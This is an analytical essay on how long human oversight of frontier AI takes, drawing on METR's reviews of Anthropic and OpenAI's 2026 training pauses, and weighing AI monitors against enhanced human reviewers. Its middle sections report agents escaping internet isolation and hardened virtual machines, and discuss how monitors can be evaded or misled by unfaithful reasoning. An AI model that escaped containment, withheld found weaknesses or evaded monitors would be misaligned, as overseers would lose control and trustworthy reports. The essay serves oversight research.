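This shows only that people still have work to do. It doesn't test Liang's main claim, that the work doubles when the size of the task does. The studies Liang cites have the same gap. One of them, a 2024 Google survey, linked a 25% increase in AI adoption to 1.5% less software delivered, but it didn't compare small tasks with large ones. A proper test would give one AI system similar tasks of different sizes and record the human hours each took. Jellyfish's records might provide a rough version, since Chen and Stratton have already predicted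 how long each task would take an engineer and could compare review times for short and long tasks.

Liang's model also implies that companies will want smaller teams, because each person with agents produces more work that colleagues have to fit together. In his example, agents that cut the human work per decision to a tenth reduce the best team size from 100 people to 18, but the job finishes only 1.8 times faster. The August version of Chen and Stratton's paper found no significant change in employment after firms adopted agents, and ruled out a fall of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. Firms may have split the same staff into smaller teams, or it may be too early to see the effect.

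## How long human oversight of AI developers took in 2026

People who decide whether an AI developer may keep training or using a model have no check comparable to running tests on code or verifying a proof in Lean, and most of their evidence comes from the developer. Two cases from 2026 are dated clearly enough to show how long these decisions take. In one, outside evaluators judged models that Anthropic had already built. In the other, OpenAI twice stopped its own training and then had to decide when to resume.

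### Sixteen weeks to judge Anthropic's July models

Anthropic's August risk report covers its models up to 15 July. METR, the nonprofit whose staff worked at Anthropic that autumn, reviewed two sections of the report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after 15 July |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | METR starts work at Anthropic | 28 |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the risk report | 30 |
| 20 October | METR publishes a review of the section on misalignment | 97 |
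| 29 October | METR's work at Anthropic ends | 106 |
| 5 November | METR publishes its review of the section on automated research | 113 |

In the November review, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If the company's models were improving twice as fast as before, those 113 days were equivalent to about seven and a half months at the old pace. They would be equivalent to about five months with METR's low figure of 1.3 times the old pace, and about eleven with its high figure of 3 times.

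The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August, before METR had given its outside view, Anthropic cited its own risk report to argue that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. METR later agreed that the risk was low, so the delay probably did no harm this time. If METR had disagreed, Anthropic would already have spent months building on those models.

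The answer also changed during the review. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. By early November, Cotra notes, the company had written in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Brinsa warns that the time between models could shrink while developers get further ahead of the people who assess them.

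Judging the July models took only part of the 16 weeks. Four weeks had passed before METR arrived, and its staff spent much of the next eleven on the wider assessment of Anthropic's pace. Narrower reviews took less time. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September, it had access to the model for ten business days. It called the result preliminary, and it did not assess the model's alignment or check compliance with Anthropic's policies. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) took at most a month to review a report on sabotage risk dated 11 February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the report itself and called their review relatively lightweight, but it still came out more than nine weeks after the report.

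### OpenAI's two pauses

Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents in which its agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It gave no start date, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the halt to July.

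The second pause has a more detailed record. The times below come mostly from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

| Step, starting on 20 September | Time |
|---|---|
| Monitoring software detects the agent's behaviour | Within 15 minutes |
| A person starts to look at the alert | 3 minutes later |
| OpenAI stops the affected run | About 2.5 hours later |
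| OpenAI pauses other work with its strongest models | Probably about 5 days after the incident |
| The pause ends | 1 October |

The fourth row is uncertain because the sources disagree about when the full pause began. 日本時事新聞 dates the whole pause from 20 September, but IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. Condon places that decision around 25 September.

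OpenAI can now stop its models much faster. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 日本時事新聞, the remaining delay comes from a cache in the software that checks whether a job has permission to run, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. Monitoring software now stops a job without waiting for a person if it detects that the model has reached the internet.

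The faster halt limits the damage an agent can do. An agent that thinks 30 times as fast as a person does 75 hours of human thinking in two and a half hours, but only about 18 minutes of it in 35 seconds. The faster halt would hardly have shortened the pause, though, because the affected run stopped less than three hours into the roughly 260 hours between the incident and 1 October. OpenAI used the rest to decide on the wider pause, find the cause, and add and test two independent layers of blocking.

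In August OpenAI had also adopted a rule that allows staff to stop an activity before they understand what happened. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A pause delays the developer's work while people investigate, but slow judgment of models already in use, as at Anthropic, exposes everyone to a risk that outsiders have not yet assessed.

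OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, applies the same principle to widening a model's use. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from isolated research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to document their safety argument before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

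Such reviews put human judgment on the critical path. Suppose a model takes 26 weeks to develop and needs three reviews of two weeks each. If AI makes development ten times faster but the reviews take as long as before, the total falls from 32 weeks to 8.6, a speedup of 3.7 times. The reviews would then take 70% of the time, and managers would have a strong reason to shorten them.

### Why judgment takes people weeks

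Reading takes up a small part of the time spent on oversight. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, and Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that nearly all of it was meaningfully new. At three minutes a page, reading it all takes a little over nine hours.

Forming a view takes longer because each question depends on the previous answer. A reviewer who sees benchmark scores rising faster may ask whether extra training compute explains it, wait for the figures, and then have to ask a researcher why two of them don't match. Several reviewers could conduct METR's fifteen or so interviews at the same time, but someone would still have to weigh the answers together. This work combines what the first section called dependent thinking and waiting. AI can shorten the thinking and prepare better questions, but the reviewer still has to wait for busy employees to reply.

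Reviewers and companies also take turns. After METR reviewed the February version of Anthropic's sabotage report, Anthropic sent a revised version on 3 March, which METR then had to review. METR also wrote two versions of its May review of the February risk report.

Getting people with authority to agree can take even longer, and extra staff do little to speed it up. Even within METR, not everyone accepted the main estimate. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group may examine the decision at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises the process. A thousand copies of a model could each write an opinion overnight, but if the rules require the committee's consent, its members still have to consider the matter and agree.

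How long human oversight takes depends partly on a company's rules. A company can let any one person stop a job but require several to agree before it resumes, so disagreement delays only the restart. It can also let one manager approve everything, which is faster but removes the protection of a second opinion.

Fazl Barez of Oxford argues in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process, and he calls for independent oversight. That would add another approval step, which takes time, but the overseers would have less to gain than the company from a quick approval.

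Some obstacles to oversight would have remained even if the reviewers had worked faster. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, midway through METR's work and before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Waiting for rare and slow failures

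Suppose evaluators want to show that an agent breaks out of its isolated environment in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no breakouts in 3,000 independent tasks would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 3,000 tasks without a breakout are enough to say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of tasks needed is about three divided by the rate. For a rate of 1 in a million, that is three million tasks. If the agent breaks out once, evaluators need about 4,700 tasks in total to support the 1 in 1,000 claim.

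Copies can run these trials at once if each trial starts afresh, none affects another and there are enough chips.

| Length of one trial | 3,000 trials in sequence | 3,000 trials at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 day | 8 years | 1 day |
| 3 months | 750 years | 3 months |

Faster thinking shortens only the part of a trial that the agent spends thinking. If a failure appears only after an agent has worked with real customers for three months, running more copies will not reveal it sooner, and 90 separate one-day trials would miss it. A new model or a major change to the old one also restarts the trial, so a developer that replaces its models every two months would never finish a three-month trial before replacing the model.

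The trials also have to resemble real use. Barez points out that testing can't reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and that training a model to pass the tests it failed may not remove the underlying problem. Evaluators need new tasks after such a fix.

Large teams make this much harder. If each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, about ten will fail. The physicist Andrea Baronchelli, also quoted by the Science Media Centre, adds that tests of single agents can't always predict how a group will behave, because the group's size can change the outcome. Evaluators would then have to count a whole team's run as one trial. OpenAI's effort on the Navier-Stokes problem used up to a century of agent time, so 3,000 runs of that size would use up to 300,000 years. The copies themselves are being tested here, and no developer has enough chips to run all the trials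 at once.

Other failures last a long time because nobody looks for them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone make a biological weapon did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered one month of that period, but it assessed a different danger, that AI agents used inside Anthropic and three other companies might act against their developer's wishes.

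The eleven-month wait was avoidable. A program that sent a forbidden test question through every route to the models each day could have found the gap within a day of its appearance. But someone would first have had to recognize the contractors' chats as a route that needed testing.

### AI reviewers and the problem of trusting them

People could not read everything that such large teams of agents write. If 10,000 agents each produce 50 tokens a second and a person reads about five, keeping up would take 100,000 people reading at once. OpenAI therefore uses AI systems as the first reviewers. Detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and look at the whole sequence of actions. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. It expects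 AI models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models, so that its safeguards improve as the models become more capable.

AI reviewers can also search for weaknesses before an incident. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company had its strongest models attack its own defences. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

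Engineers can verify a finding like that by repeating the escape, so they don't have to trust the model that found it. A report that no weakness exists is much harder to verify, because the model may have missed one, or found one and not reported it.

The same problem affects AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes down, but The Next Web reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches may also share its blind spots.

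The rule of three applies to monitors too. To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 break-outs, evaluators would need to see it catch about 3,000 in a row. Real break-outs are too rare for that. Evaluators can stage them, but an agent that is really trying to avoid detection may behave differently from one in a staged break-out.

People can still check the monitor, which takes far less time than checking every alert. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used until 21 July to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in use, though METR has not verified the fixes. Three weeks of testing can improve the handling of millions of later actions. But testers have to repeat the work when the monitor changes or the models it watches become much more capable.

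### How overseers could lose their skill

An AI reviewer that does its job well may leave people less able to supervise it. Suppose a team used to investigate 50 alerts a week, and an AI system now settles 49 of them. The remaining alert is probably among the hardest, and the staff now get only a fiftieth as much practice. People who join later will never have worked through the easy cases. Woodruff raised a similar worry about code review.

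Experience also goes out of date. Someone who learned to recognise the tricks of last year's models may not recognise this year's, and faster progress makes the problem worse.

Skilled people are also hard to replace. A developer can start another copy of an AI reviewer in minutes, but a person may need years to learn the work. Outside evaluators also compete with the companies they assess for the same few people. Bot Mutiny reports that one member of METR's team had talked to Anthropic about a job and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict of interest had to review the person's work.

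People worry that staff who oversee AI will lose skill, but so far no one has measured this. Developers could do so by mixing staged break-ins with ordinary alerts and asking staff to judge them without seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. If the staff caught 90 of 100 staged break-ins in January and 65 of 100 in July, the decline would be clear. With only 20 cases each time, a fall from 18 to 13 could easily be chance. At 20 minutes a case, 100 staged cases would take each person about 33 hours, not counting the ordinary alerts. A company in a hurry might be reluctant to spend that time on work its AI system already does, but the test would also give staff some of the practice they had lost.

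## Enhanced humans against fast copies, in research and in oversight

If human overseers are too slow to keep up with AI, one response is to make them more intelligent. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for this on the website of their book about superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want the world to shut down the leading AI companies first and then give enhanced researchers years or decades to work out how to build superhuman AI safely. They don't expect enhanced humans to win a race against AI.

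### What smarter overseers are supposed to add

*Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people are bad at knowing whether they have solved a problem. Alchemists were often sure they could turn lead into gold, and today's researchers may be no better at judging ideas for controlling AI. Scientists usually learn from failed attempts, but a failed attempt to control a superhuman AI might leave no chance to try again. Giving the problem to an AI system doesn't help if nobody can tell whether its answer is safe. Einstein worked out general relativity from very little evidence by thinking hard. People one or two steps beyond him might notice their own biases and stop expecting clever-sounding ideas to work when they don't.

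Enhanced humans might also be easier to trust, because their brains and emotions would be much like everyone else's. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that enhanced humans might write better treaties and policies, and that faster progress in science and medicine would leave less reason to rush AI.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, works on ways to raise human intelligence. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, TsviBT (2025) argues that extra intelligence helps careful people more than reckless ones. Someone trying to build powerful AI can fail many times and learn from each failure, while someone trying to make it safe may get only one attempt. He concedes that some of the extra talent would go into making AI more powerful.

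Some commenters on *How to Make Superbabies*, a proposal for editing the genes of embryos, doubt that enhanced humans would be safe. One pointed out that many of history's villains believed themselves superior to their victims. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the risk of a power grab seriously and recommends enhancing intelligence slowly, choosing visibly altruistic people, and giving them a well-designed institution to work in.

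### How much smarter, and how soon

TsviBT's goal is to create many people whose abilities are seven standard deviations above average. On an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15, that would be a score of 205. Only one person in a trillion would be that able by chance, and about a hundred billion people have ever lived.

TsviBT's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* rates choosing or editing genes before birth as the most promising route. A genetic score predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many gene variants. Existing scores explain a little over 12% of the variation in IQ, so their correlation with IQ is about a third. Raising an embryo's score by ten standard deviations should therefore raise its IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, which is less than half of the goal of seven standard deviations. Reaching that goal with the same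 change in score would require a score that explains about half of the variation in IQ.

Even 50 points may be too optimistic. Commenters on "How to Make Superbabies" objected that many of the variants in such scores only sit near the ones that affect intelligence, so editing them might do nothing. Variants that each help a little could also overshoot when someone combines hundreds of them. Defenders of the post replied that nearly all the effects researchers can detect are additive.

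Children also take a long time to become researchers. In the discussion under TsviBT's *New cause area* (2026), one commenter puts this at 20 to 25 years from birth, and TsviBT puts it at 15 to 20. The technology isn't ready either. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, September 2026) describes a New York company, Origin Genomics, that was still testing its editing method on cells. The company wants to repair genes that cause disease, which is a much smaller change than raising intelligence.

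Suppose the method needs ten more years of research and the first children then need 20 years to grow up. If AI made the research ten times faster, the total would fall only from 30 years to 21. *How to Make Superbabies* gives a more than 50% chance that AI takes over the world before the first such generation grows up, and presents the children as a backup plan in case people cannot make AI safe. TsviBT thinks the work is worthwhile even if AI probably arrives within 15 years, because if a pause or a slowdown delays AI, having a solution in 40 years instead of 50 might lower the risk of human extinction by about a percentage point.

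Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for enhanced children to grow up. But TsviBT's optimistic upper estimate of the gain from editing genes in adult brains is two or three standard deviations, partly because many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood. Brain implants currently provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks it would take more than a million to have a major effect on problem-solving. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that a wider connection may not make a person form the next useful thought much sooner.

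One method on TsviBT's list is to simulate a scanned brain on a computer. Like an AI, the simulation could run faster than the original brain and exist in many copies, so it would no longer be an enhanced human in the sense used here. He considers this method riskier than the others, because the simulated mind might have distorted values and even a partial success could lead to dangerous AI.

### Limits on human thinking speed

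Reading speed is the easiest limit to measure. Marc Brysbaert combined 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* and found that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that rate, a person reads about 86,000 words in a six-hour day. A model that writes 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's Ultrafast service, produces that much in about two and a half minutes.

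Brysbaert and Vantieghem (2023), in *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, timed 94 adults reading short texts and recorded speeds from 129 to 878 words a minute. The participants only had to say when they had finished, so the fastest may have skimmed. But even a reviewer who read three times as fast as average with full understanding would fall a day behind the model every seven and a half minutes.

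Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people also act slowly, turning information into behaviour at about 10 bits a second while their senses collect about a billion. A good typist, for example, might produce ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that speech carries about 39 bits a second. It also cites critics who think the 10-bit limit applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement. Oversight is deliberate thought, so reviewers would still largely face the limit. But bits a second don't measure the quality of a decision, and a good one-bit answer to whether a model should be released can take weeks.

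People also make decisions one at a time. When participants in laboratory tests respond to two signals that arrive close together, choosing the first response delays the second by several hundred milliseconds. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* attributes this delay to the stage of choosing a response, which cannot work on two tasks in parallel. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* describes this bottleneck as virtually immutable.

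Those experiments involve pressing buttons, so they are weak evidence about supervising AI over hours. Julien Danjou, who heads a company, acknowledges this in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*, where he uses them to explain his own experience. He has 5 to 20 AI agents working for him at once and admits that he sometimes approves an email he hasn't really read. He borrows a formula from research on drone operators, in which the number of agents one person can supervise is the time an agent can work alone divided by the time it then needs from the person. If an agent works for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise six. If the agents become ten times faster, each works for only three minutes but still needs five minutes of attention, so one person can't keep up with even one. An enhanced supervisor who decides three times as fast could handle 1.8 of these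 faster agents.

Sleep and rest limit the hours a person can work. A 40-hour working week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours, so staffing one post around the clock takes at least five people, and each new shift has to learn what the last one knew. Limited hours matter less in a laboratory, where cells grow overnight while the researchers sleep. But an overseer who starts at nine in the morning may already have fifteen hours of fast agents' work to review.

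### A worked comparison

The three-part formula from the first section shows how these limits affect a race between AI and enhanced humans. Suppose AI runs 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as an ordinary person, as in Forethought's interviews. An enhanced human works alone and thinks three times as effectively as an ordinary person, so all the thinking takes a third of the usual time. The factor of three is a guess, because nobody knows how effective such a person would be. The shares of waiting and thinking below are also guesses.

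In laboratory research, AI would need 0.607 of the time an ordinary person needs (0.6 + 0.2/30 + 0.2/900). The enhanced human would need 0.733 (0.6 + 0.4/3).

| Job | Waiting | Dependent thinking | Divisible thinking | AI speedup | Enhanced human speedup | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.65 | 1.36 | 1.2 |
| Software work | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
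| Review that is nearly all thought | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 14.2 | 2.7 | 5.2 |

AI is barely faster than the enhanced human in the laboratory, but it is five times as fast in review. Most of the review is dependent thinking, which limits the gain from AI's copies but not from its speed. A thousand copies at human speed would finish the review 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary person, while the enhanced human would finish it 2.7 times as fast. AI overtakes the enhanced human once each copy thinks roughly twice as fast as an ordinary person. To match AI's full speed in review, 14.2 times that of an ordinary person, the enhanced human would have to think roughly 47 times as effectively as an ordinary person.

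Oversight doesn't always match the last row. METR's reviewers spent much of their time interviewing busy employees and waiting for data. If a review is 50% waiting, 30% dependent thinking and 20% divisible thinking, the AI's speedup is 1.96 and the enhanced human's is 1.5, so the AI's lead falls to a factor of 1.3. However, the wait depends on how fast other people answer, and an AI reviewer that questioned AI researchers could get answers in seconds.

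### Whether reviewers can keep up with the work

Human reviewers need only keep up with the work they check, even if an AI reviewer would be faster. Suppose that before AI, one ordinary reviewer could just keep up with one project. If AI makes laboratory research 1.65 times as fast, that reviewer falls behind, but an enhanced reviewer can do the job in 60% of the working week. In software, where AI makes the work 9.3 times as fast, the enhanced reviewer can check only 29% of it. After one year, the backlog would take the reviewer another 2.4 years to clear.

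The result for laboratories depends on several assumptions. The table changes one at a time.

| Change | Laboratory work | Software work | Enhanced review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.65 | 9.3 | 2.7 |
| Each review contains twice as much material | 1.65 | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| Enhanced humans think twice as effectively, not three times | 1.65 | 9.3 | 1.9 |
| Enhanced humans think ten times as effectively | 1.65 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
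| AI thinks 5 times as fast as people, not 30 | 1.56 | 6.9 | 2.7 |
| AI does the divisible part of the review | 1.65 | 9.3 | 4.0 |
| Each of the 30 copies has its own project | 49 | 231 | 2.7 |

Each review will probably contain more material, since agents can attach extra tests, charts and explanations to everything they do. Once a review contains about 1.8 times as much as before, the enhanced reviewer can't keep up even with the laboratory. People could check less if they trusted the system more, but Liang argues that the experience needed to learn how far to trust it grows in proportion to the amount of work.

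The last row is worse for the reviewers. If 30 copies each run their own laboratory project, they finish 49 times as much research as one ordinary person, and checking it would take 18 enhanced reviewers. But the copies would need 30 times the laboratory equipment, so slow experiments help overseers only while equipment limits how many experiments can run at once.

Several enhanced reviewers could divide the projects among themselves, and four would be enough for the software work in the first row. But they would be hard to find if the first enhanced people were still children. *Human-AI Complementarity* describes another option, amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. In the example, an ordinary person whose AI assistants do all the divisible work reviews 1.54 times as fast as before, which is nearly fast enough for the laboratory. That person could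 start today, but would have to decide how far to trust the assistants.

Reviewers could also check less often as AI becomes more reliable. Liang treats an agent's errors as a random walk, in which small mistakes push the work in different directions and partly cancel out, so the typical distance from the intended path grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the error at each step is half as large, the agent can take four times as many steps before it strays too far. If software work ran at 9.3 times the old pace, it would then need only 2.3 times as many checks in the same period, which an enhanced reviewer could manage.

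This works only if the errors are random. An agent that has misunderstood its goal, or is pursuing a different one, keeps moving in the same wrong direction. Halving that error allows only twice as many steps between checks, so the software would need 4.7 times as many checks as before.

### Required approval and the pressure to drop it

A rule that requires a person's approval keeps human judgment in the process however fast AI becomes, but it also gives developers a reason to get rid of it. Suppose that without AI, a project takes ten weeks of work and two weeks of approval. A rival that skipped approval would finish in ten weeks instead of twelve, which is 1.2 times as fast.

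| Project | Rival's advantage with ordinary reviewers | Rival's advantage with enhanced reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory research by AI | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Software work by AI | 2.9 | 1.7 |

With AI doing the software work, the project takes just over a week, but an ordinary reviewer still needs two weeks to approve it. A rival that skips approval can finish nearly three projects in the time the careful developer needs for one. Enhanced reviewers cut approval to about five days, which reduces the temptation to skip it. In the laboratory, approval adds relatively little time with either kind of reviewer, because the experiments take six weeks.

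Slow experiments protect human oversight because they give reviewers time to think between decisions and reduce the benefit of leaving them out. An AI developer whose experiments run in minutes has neither protection.

Approval can lose its value even without a rival. Danjou blames his careless approvals on running more agents than he can follow. Requiring a signature doesn't ensure that the signer understands the work. If a board has to decide on ten models a month but has time to study only two, it has to delay the other eight or approve them without understanding them. Enhanced members might have time to study five or six, but they would face the same choice about the rest.

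A law that applied to every developer in a country would remove the domestic advantage of skipping approval, but a developer abroad might still skip it. *If Anyone Builds It* avoids this problem by calling for a halt to frontier development everywhere before enhanced people start work. It says that enhanced people probably couldn't solve alignment under the time pressure of an arms race, and the comparison above supports that view. Even if they did the thinking three times as effectively as today's researchers, a problem that would take 60 years would still take them 20, which might be acceptable during a halt.

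An agreed halt would also solve much of the immediate problem without anyone becoming smarter. Enhanced humans would then matter afterwards, for example if ordinary researchers could not find a safe way to resume. TsviBT spent about a decade on alignment research and concluded that more money and people hardly help at the moment. If he is right, a longer halt on its own might not be enough.

### When better judgment beats speed

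The comparison so far assumes that everyone does the work equally well, but supporters of enhancement mainly expect it to improve decisions. In laboratory research, a small improvement in judgment would be enough to match AI. An enhanced researcher who needs ten experiments where AI needs twelve finishes at almost the same time. One who needs half as many experiments finishes 2.7 times as fast as an ordinary person, compared with 1.65 times for AI. AI could not reach 2.7 by thinking faster, because faster thinking can speed up the original list of experiments by at most 1.67 times.

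In a review that is nearly all thinking, a person would have to skip about four-fifths of the steps to match AI's speed. A better argument for human judgment in such a review is that a mistake can waste much more time than a slow review. Suppose a developer needs 20 approvals, each of which takes an ordinary reviewer a week. Suppose also that an AI reviewer is right 95% of the time and an enhanced human 99%.

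| | AI reviewer | Enhanced human |
|---|---|---|
| Time for 20 decisions | 1.4 weeks | 7.3 weeks |
| Chance of making no mistakes | 36% | 82% |
| Expected mistakes | 1 | 0.2 |
| Total time if each mistake costs two weeks | 3.4 weeks | 7.7 weeks |
| Total time if each mistake costs a year | 53 weeks | 18 weeks |

In this example, the enhanced human is the better choice once a mistake sets the work back by more than about seven and a half weeks. If a mistake can't be undone, speed helps little, which is why supporters of enhancement emphasize problems that allow only one attempt. Most code reviews concern mistakes that a team can fix within days, so speed matters more there.

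AI could use its extra speed to be more careful. An AI reviewer could do five reviews in the time an enhanced human needs for one, though repeating a review doesn't catch errors that all copies share.

It is also uncertain whether intelligence improves judgment that much. TsviBT acknowledges that even very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but thinks this is harder for people who understand a danger well enough for it to feel concrete. *If Anyone Builds It* expects enhanced researchers to know when they don't know, which nobody can test until such people exist. For now, researchers could ask reviewers of different ability to judge the same AI-written plans, some with hidden flaws. The argument for enhancement would look weaker if the most able reviewers caught hardly more flaws than average ones, and stronger if they caught many more, though only for abilities within the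 range tested.

The AI reviewer might also become as accurate as the enhanced human, which would leave trust as the only reason to prefer the human. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, attributes the difficulty of supervising AI to its pace, scale and opacity. Greater intelligence might help people understand an opaque system, but by the numbers above it does little about pace and scale.

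Enhanced humans might therefore do more good by checking the AI reviewer than by replacing it. If the AI reviewer worked at full speed, one enhanced human could recheck about 19% of its decisions. A human who chose these at random and recognised every fault they saw would miss a fault that appeared in ten separate decisions only 12% of the time, but would miss one that appeared once 81% of the time. The human would therefore also need a good way to recognise which decisions could do irreversible harm, and would have to check all of those.
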